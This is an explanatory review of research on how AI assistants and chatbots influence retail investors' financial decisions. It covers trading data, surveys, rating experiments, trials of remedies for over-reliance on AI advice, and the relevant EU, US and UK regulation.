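The assistant recommended index funds far more often than investors asked about them. About buying a fund, there were 3.5% of prompts, but 18% of answers recommended one. When an investor didn't name a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. Investors followed 36% of the answers that recommended buying, doing so within ten trading days, though some had probably been planning the purchase anyway.

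People who choose to use an AI assistant may also differ from people who don't. Baldinger addressed this with a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which compares investors who started using the assistant at different times. Suppose one group starts in March and another in September. Between those months, index funds rise from 30% to 42% of the first group's purchases, and from 30% to 34% of the second group's. The increases are 12 and 4 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the assistant is the difference, 8 points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as a fall in technology shares. The researcher repeats the comparison for other starting dates and averages the results.

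In the real data, adopting the assistant raised the share of new purchases that went to index funds rather than individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. According to Gupta, this was about 23% of the average before adoption, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%. The change appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. Investors' purchases also became less risky and had lower fees.

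The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in step without the assistant. They were not drifting apart beforehand, which supports the assumption. But it would still fail if many investors decided to sort out their finances, opened the assistant and bought an index fund in the same week.

In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote its assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to recommend specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The fund share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Investors had not chosen either change, so their own resolutions are an unlikely explanation, although many people do rearrange their investments at the turn of the year. As in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a few lines of instructions that users never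 saw apparently changed what they bought.

### What the improvement was worth

Baldinger also estimated each investor's *return loss*, the expected return that they gave up through poor diversification. Owning shares in only five companies, for example, carries risks that a broad fund would spread out, so a diversified portfolio would have a higher expected return for the same overall risk. Return loss fell by an average of 43 basis points (0.43 of a percentage point) after adoption, and by 101 basis points for the less diversified portfolios. On a portfolio of $100,000, those are expected gains of $430 and $1,010 a year, though actual returns over a few months could easily have been better or worse.

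This is strong evidence against the idea that AI advice generally leads people into worse investments. It fits Choukhmane and colleagues' finding that chatbots' general advice is mostly sound. But trading records don't show how confident investors felt, or whether they understood why they were buying a fund. An investor who buys an index fund only because a fluent answer impressed her still ends up better diversified, but an equally fluent answer could have persuaded her to buy something worse.

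The average also doesn't show whether particular people were harmed, because the effect varied a lot between investors. A measure of diversification doesn't cover other mistakes, such as those about taxes and retirement, which investors on the platform also asked about. By that measure, the British pension saver would have counted as a success if she had put her excess contribution into an index fund.

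Gupta reports that investors were more likely to follow answers that included more about their portfolios, whereas other personal details had no detectable effect. This association may not be causal, because people who were ready to buy may have asked questions that get detailed answers. Still, it fits the earlier suggestion that personal details are persuasive when relevant to the decision.

Mezzi passes customers' portfolio data to the model automatically, so its assistant's advice may be more persuasive and more suitable than a general chatbot's. An assistant with access to the pension saver's accounts could at least have detected her pension withdrawal.

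The result may also depend on what people ask for. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for stock recommendations every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios, mostly of companies with heavy media coverage. These portfolios did not reliably beat comparable stocks. A saver who asks which shares to buy may therefore get a list of companies in the news, even if a general question about where to put her money might have led to index funds.

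### Other traces of AI in trading

Trading data from outside Mezzi also suggest that small investors act on what chatbots tell them. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which researchers had ChatGPT assess the tone of 19 years of earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors. After ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to line up with its assessments, and this link almost vanished during ChatGPT outages. The outages make it hard to argue that investors had reached the same conclusions on their own, but the link doesn't show that they traded well.

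Investors may also mistake a chatbot's answer for an independent opinion. In a CUHK Business School article about a study of Chinese investors' questions to an AI platform, the researcher Fan Wu says generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". If so, when someone excited about a popular share asks a chatbot about it, the answer may reflect the market's enthusiasm, and they may take it as confirmation.

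*Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written posts had different effects on two investment sites. On Seeking Alpha, which curates its articles, AI content helped share prices reflect information. On Reddit's WallStreetBets, which the researchers describe as unmoderated, it stimulated discussion and amplified trading that was not based on information. These are effects on whole markets, so they don't show whether any particular reader made a mistake.

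### Advice from an AI and a banker

Many banks will probably have staff review AI advice before customers see it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested how customers respond to this in a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The AI was a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on personal loans. It gave a risk rating and a recommendation on whether to invest, so the experiment involved no dialogue.

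The researchers first had 27 bankers assess loans, see the AI's risk ratings and then give their final recommendations. In autumn 2021, they offered customers at two branches €100 to invest in each of ten loans. The 130 customers in the final analysis decided once on their own and once after getting advice. At least a tenth of participants received a real payout from one of their decisions. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI, another that it came from a banker working with an AI, and a third only that it came from a banker, although that banker had also used the AI.

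For four of the loans, the AI and the banker with the AI gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they believed a banker had been involved and 68% of the time when they believed it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, customers were also more likely to follow advice from the banker with the AI, after the researchers accounted for differences in the advice.

Adding the banker did not make the advice more accurate, since the AI alone and the banker with the AI each gave the right recommendation for seven of the ten loans. Customers also followed the advice about equally often whether they were told about the banker alone or about both the banker and the AI, which suggests they did not think the combination was especially expert. Yang and colleagues conclude from a further online experiment that human involvement mainly makes people more comfortable with advice,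 particularly when an investment is risky.

The extra comfort led customers to follow the advice more often, which earned them more money. If the advice had been bad, following it more often would have lost them money. The experiment therefore supports part of the claim, that something unrelated to accuracy can lead people to rely on advice, but the cause here was a person's involvement rather than a long explanation.

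Greubel and colleagues, by contrast, found that chatbots were more persuasive than human advisers who had no financial training. Their advisers had to make a case in their own words, whereas the customers in Yang and colleagues' study never talked to the banker. People may feel more comfortable with a human adviser and still find a chatbot's arguments more convincing.

### How many people use AI for money questions

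Survey estimates of the share of people who use AI for financial decisions range from a fifth to three-quarters. The highest comes from SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026). SoFi is a US financial company with its own AI guide, so it has an interest in making AI seem popular. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports a survey by the data company J.D. Power. British figures are lower. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a survey by the fund manager Fidelity International, and DIY Investor's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports one by the trading platform eToro. Kapadia and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey that asked where people had sought financial guidance.

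| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoFi, October 2026 | Investors | Using AI for investment decisions | 75% |
| J.D. Power, reported August 2026 | 4,000 people in the US | Using AI to help manage finances in the past three months | 40% |
| Fidelity International | UK investors, within a survey of 13,000 in Europe and Asia Pacific | Using generative AI to support investment decisions | 23% |
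| eToro, October 2025 | 1,000 UK investors | Using AI tools to pick or alter investments | 18% |
| US survey cited by Kapadia and colleagues | Adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | Using AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for it | 18% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions the surveys asked. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a bond may count as a user in one survey and not in another. The J.D. Power figure is perhaps the most useful for the US, because it covers a large sample, a definite period and money matters in general, but it doesn't show how many people made a decision based on an AI's answer.

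In Fidelity's survey, 36% of British investors aged 18 to 34 used generative AI, compared with 5% of those over 55. This gap matters because many of the most complicated decisions, such as how to draw a pension, come late in life. Older people seem more willing to ask AI in the US. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, reports that 30% of baby boomers in a 2025 survey by the finance company Intuit Credit Karma had asked AI for financial advice.

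### How far people say they trust it

Most investors in SoFi's survey said they trusted AI, though many also checked its information. Other surveys suggest more caution. In the US survey that Kapadia and colleagues cite, people had the most confidence in professional advisers and much less in AI. Among the AI users in J.D. Power's survey, more than a third said the advice helped them make smarter financial decisions, about the same share as for advice from their bank. *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (Diamant, 2026) reports findings from the bank HSBC that wealthy investors used AI for research but gave human advisers the final say.

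These answers, together with the FCA's finding that few British consumers trust AI not to mislead them, suggest that people don't believe everything a chatbot tells them. But wealthy investors can afford an adviser to have the final say. People who can't afford one may act on a chatbot's answer even if they trust it no more than wealthy investors do.

### Reported losses and gains

In a company's survey, 19% of respondents said they had lost more than $100 after following financial advice from AI. The survey can't establish that the advice caused the losses. A $10,000 investment in a fund can lose $100 in a day, so the 19% could include people who bought a sensible fund on a chatbot's advice and checked the price at a bad moment. The survey also didn't compare them with people who decided alone or followed a friend's tip, some of whom must have lost $100 too.

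Surveys that report gains have the same weakness. Among people in Credit Karma's survey who had asked AI for financial advice, nine in ten members of Generation X and just over eight in ten baby boomers said it had helped them improve their financial situation.

Individual stories can't settle the question either. Michigan Public interviewed David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio who often asks ChatGPT for advice, but frequent use is not evidence of a loss. The retired woman in Live Science's article is hypothetical. To verify a case of harm, an investigator would need the whole conversation, the person's financial records and good reason to think that the person would otherwise have chosen better. To show an illusion of clarity, the investigator would also need a record of how sure the person felt at the time, because people are bad at reconstructing this once they know the outcome.

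### Ratings of AI, expert and online-community styles

Kapadia and colleagues' ratings experiment gives more direct evidence about how people judge the advice itself. They report it in two papers, *Trustworthy FinAInce* and *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). Both describe the same design and apparently the same 285 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

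Participants read about people facing financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a credit card or whether to sell part of a large holding in one company. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote a neutral, analytical answer to each problem. The researchers rewrote each answer twice, once in the measured style of a financial planner who explains principles and trade-offs, and once in the chatty style of an online forum user who draws on personal experience. All three versions had the same facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a wrong one, and some saw no label.

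The table shows how the other two styles compared with the AI style, in standard deviations. A dash means there was no reliable difference.

| | Expert style | Online-community style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Clear reasoning | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Acknowledges risks | – | −0.17 |
| Likely to mislead someone with limited financial knowledge | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Comes from a knowledgeable source | +0.20 | −0.19 |
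| Would trust it | +0.24 | – |
| Would feel comfortable following it | +0.23 | – |

People rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of the ten questions, and rated the AI style most likely to mislead a novice. When they saw all three styles side by side, 47% ranked the expert style first, 29% the online-community style and 24% the AI style. About two-thirds of the participants had used AI for their personal finances at least once.

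This result is evidence against the idea that people trust anything a chatbot writes. Prejudice against machines can't explain it either, because people still preferred the expert style on eight of the ten questions when the advice had no label.

But participants trusted the same recommendation more when it read as if a financial planner had written it, so they were not detecting bad advice. A company can tell its chatbot to write that way without improving its recommendations. In a descriptive analysis, participants rated even the unchanged AI text about half a standard deviation higher for overall quality when it had an expert label than when it had no label.

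The ratings also show that clear writing is not enough to win trust. People found the online-community style at least as readable as the expert style, but they thought it came from a less knowledgeable source and trusted it no more than the AI style. Yet 66% said clear reasoning had influenced their rankings and 60% said ease of reading had, while only 7% chose the displayed source. People don't always know what has influenced them, but they evidently considered clarity a good reason to prefer one piece of advice to another.

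Judging advice to a stranger differs from getting advice in one's own conversation. The researchers included the relevant facts in each problem, so no one could overlook a withdrawal, as the pension saver did. Participants had no favourite answer to defend and had not spent half an hour explaining their plans. They also had to rate whether the advice might mislead someone, something few people consider when they have just requested an answer. They were rating the risk to a person with limited financial knowledge, and many of them may not have seen themselves that way.

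Some of the differences could make people more careful in real life, because they have their own money at stake and can ask the chatbot to explain anything that looks doubtful. Mezzi's customers were in that position, and they often bought what the assistant recommended. Kapadia and colleagues asked only whether people would feel comfortable following the advice, so the two results don't contradict each other. For a better comparison, researchers could ask investors like Mezzi's customers to rate each answer when they receive it, then check whether they followed the advice they had rated as likely to mislead.

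## Trials of remedies: uncertainty, sources, disclosure and tasks that make users think

A good remedy would make people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to follow right advice. Making people distrust all chatbot advice would not achieve this, since most of what chatbots recommend about saving and diversifying is sound. Researchers have tested several remedies on people, mostly with medical questions, logic puzzles and mazes, though one large trial used decisions about consumer credit.

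### Saying "I'm not sure"

The simplest remedy is to add a few words of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people in the US answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

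| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped more when the AI was wrong than they hurt when it was right, although this breakdown was exploratory. Across all the questions, the first-person group got 73% right, compared with 64% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group got 68%, but its improvement over no hedging could be due to chance. People without AI did about as well as the first-person group (74%), which is unsurprising given how often this AI was wrong.

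The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether an answer was right. The table gives a rough threshold for when a hedge is worth adding. A first-person hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones, so it helps on average when the chance of an error is above 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would therefore do more harm than good by hedging every answer. It would have to hedge only doubtful answers, as in the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, where wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

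Hedging did not reliably slow people down overall, but first-person hedges reduced their willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Impersonal hedges did not reduce it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though that wording was more effective.

### Showing where the doubt lies

A reader can't tell from a single hedge which part of a long answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 people, using similar medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were again wrong. One group saw plain answers, and another also saw a single uncertainty score. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score, and a fourth saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red.

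| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 83% | 52% | 4.25 |
| Single score | 77% | 55% | 4.09 |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 52% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate or reliably changed how long they took. Highlighting led people to follow the AI more often overall, but there was no sign that it helped them choose when to follow it. The highlights show how uncertain the model's choice of each word was, which is a poor guide to accuracy for a layperson. For example, uncertainty can be high when the model is choosing between "large" and "big" but low when it writes a false number.

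The single score and the diagram did lower people's confidence in their own answers. This was an improvement if people were overconfident, but a five-point scale can't show whether they were. The diagram also discouraged checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without going elsewhere, but people who saw it judged reliability no better than those who saw plain answers.

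The diagram trial also came closest to testing whether it helps to present the case against a recommendation, because the diagram marked each argument as supporting or attacking the answer. People followed wrong answers exactly as often as before. The scores may have had their own effect, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the counter-arguments. It may also matter who comes up with the objections. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers became much less overconfident after they listed reasons for and against both answers themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar exercise in medicine, in which a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

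### A standing reminder to verify

Most chatbots already display a general warning that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a version of it on 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. The researchers compared the groups with a ratio:

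ARR = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

This measure covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Suppose people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. A remedy that cuts these rates to 45% and 30% makes people warier but leaves the ratio at 1.5. A remedy that cuts only the rate for bad advice, to 30%, raises the ratio to 2.

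Of the three remedies, only the reminder reliably raised the ratio on the logic questions. People who saw it followed less of the bad advice and more of the good. Highlighting uncertain words also reduced over-reliance, but people tended to reject more good advice. In the jar task, none of the remedies raised the ratio.

In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly. The reminder reduced this problem on the logic questions among people who followed the advice. But each participant saw the reminder only four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears under every answer, and a saver who uses a chatbot daily has probably stopped reading it.

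### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to interrupt people before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 people who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. These three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

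| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The interruptions prevented a quarter of the cases of over-reliance, but people still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, averaging roughly 67% with an interruption and 72% without. People also tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and liked most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily pick a harmful one.

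People who enjoy demanding thinking got better at both steps of the task, finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Those who enjoy it less got better at finding the ingredient but did not reliably improve on the whole task.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such interventions can make people defer to AI more. Deciding first is not enough protection against a persuasive conversation. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, but users of the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned most of their right answers when the AI disagreed.

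### Making an answer cheaper to check

People may skip checking an AI's answer because it seems to take more effort than it is worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong answers. In harder mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced over-reliance. Easier-to-follow explanations and a larger reward for being right each reduced it further.

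A check is worth roughly the chance of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake would cost. If a saver has a 5% chance of making an error that would cost her £5,000, a reliable check is worth £250 to her, which is well worth ten minutes of her time. The investors in the two-fund experiment had only pennies at stake, so checking was worth much less to them.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier studies and reaches a similar conclusion. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation.

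Links to sources are the most familiar way to make checking easier, and in the Theta experiment they reduced agreement with wrong answers. But people check less than they say. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link on about a third of questions but reported relying on their own reading of the links on about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of titles as reading the links. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. This gap is a reason for caution about the FCA's survey, in which most people who had chosen a financial product with AI said they had compared its advice with other sources.

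### Questions that make users reason

A chatbot can also ask questions designed to make users reason about its answer. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that such questions help people spot flawed claims. In their own experiment, by contrast, the assistant asked clarifying questions before answering, and these led people to check less. After making its recommendation, the pension saver's chatbot might have asked, "What could make your allowance lower than £60,000?", which would at least have given her a reason to look it up.

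Bo and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the conclusion from the advice. On the logic questions, the chatbot argued for an option without naming it. On the jar task, it gave every step of the calculation except the last. People became better at rejecting bad advice on both tasks, but they also took significantly longer. On the logic questions, they tended to make less use of good advice. On the jar task, more of them ignored good estimates altogether, perhaps because they didn't want to do the calculation.

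### Fuller explanations of credit decisions

Britain's financial regulator published *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on whether explanations help consumers catch an algorithm's mistakes. The researchers showed 8,860 British adults five invented credit applications, each with the algorithm's decision and an explanation. Two decisions were right and three were wrong. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct judgment.

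The baseline explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had ignored. A second showed only the factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered. A third combined these factors with details about the data, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

| | All available data | Factors used | Factors and data details | Same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
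| Accepted a correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Accepted a correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted that one factor had decided everything | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted that a relevant factor was missing | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
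| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident and worse at spotting its mistakes. They did understand its decisions better, since more of them knew which factor mattered most, but this didn't help them judge whether it should have made those decisions. This is the closest any trial in consumer finance has come to demonstrating an illusion of clarity.

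The largest drop was for a missing factor, where the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £280,000 because its rule left out income. Fewer than a third of people objected when the exact rule was on the screen. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, when they should have asked whether it was a good rule. The extra information may also have made the error harder to find.

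Every group received an explanation, so the results don't show that explanations are worse than no explanation. The baseline may also have had an advantage because it drew attention to data that the other explanations left out. Participants rated their confidence only once, at the end, so the trial can't show how sure they were of each wrong decision. The explanations were also static, so participants couldn't ask questions.

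### A rewritten fund recommendation

Taken together, the trials suggest that a recommendation should contain something the reader can check. The following rewrite is an illustration that nobody has tested. It uses the fees from the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, converted into pounds, and a saver who invests £45 a month. A confident recommendation might read:

> Fund A is clearly the better choice for you. It takes only £2 from each purchase, while fund B takes £6, so more of your money is invested from the start.

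The advice is right for this saver, but someone who invests £100 a month could receive the same words and lose money by following them. The rewrite states the deciding fact, the number to check and the condition that would reverse the recommendation:

> Fund A costs you less because you invest only £45 a month. You can check this by adding the purchase fee, as a percentage of £45, to the management fee. The total is 4.4% + 9% = 13.4% for fund A and 13.3% + 3% = 16.3% for fund B. If you invest £67 or more a month, fund B costs less.

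A saver who actually invests £100 can now see that the advice doesn't apply to her. Similarly, the pension recommendation could have read "pay in the whole bonus, unless you have ever taken taxable cash out of a pension".

The credit experiment is a reason to test such rewrites before using them. The new version contains an explicit rule, and readers may check the arithmetic without asking whether the two funds track the same index. The format also depends on the chatbot stating the right condition. If the model lacks information about the lower pension allowance, its advice will omit that warning but would still look more careful than before.

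### What the law requires

Financial regulation mostly governs what firms disclose and recommend. Greubel and colleagues reviewed the main European and American rules in August 2026.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required that users learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't cover whose interests the chatbot serves, and even telling investors about the bank's interest made no measurable difference in the two-fund experiment. The Act also bans manipulative AI, but only under strict conditions, including significant harm, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice.

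MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, goes further. A chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on an investor's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice. The firm behind it must then act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest, assess whether the investment is suitable and consider whether an equivalent one would also meet the client's needs. Using AI doesn't reduce these duties, but they may not apply if the chatbot recommends only a provider, as the one in the experiment did.

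In the US, the rules depend on what the firm does and how it is regulated. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest when they make recommendations to ordinary customers. They can't satisfy it through disclosure alone and must consider costs and reasonable alternatives. According to the SEC, recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest.

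Greubel and colleagues propose that firms should not recommend a dominated product without documenting a reason specific to the client. This rule would cover the worse fund in their experiment, but not the pension saver's mistake, which did not involve choosing between products.

None of these rules requires firms to ask how confident a client is or to check directly whether that confidence is warranted. The AI Act's disclosure duty covers whether clients are told that the adviser is an AI, while MiFID II and Regulation Best Interest cover whether the recommendation suits the client. A rule about confidence would be hard to apply to individual clients, because calibration can't be measured from one decision.

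Firms could test it across groups of customers. Britain's Consumer Duty, which sets standards for how financial firms treat their customers, comes closest to requiring this. Belton and colleagues say it requires firms to equip customers to make properly informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes. A bank could do so by showing volunteers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations from its assistant and recording how sure they were of each. The duty as described doesn't specify such a test. In the credit experiment, asking only whether people found the explanations helpful would have taught a bank little, because more than 90% of people in every group said they did.
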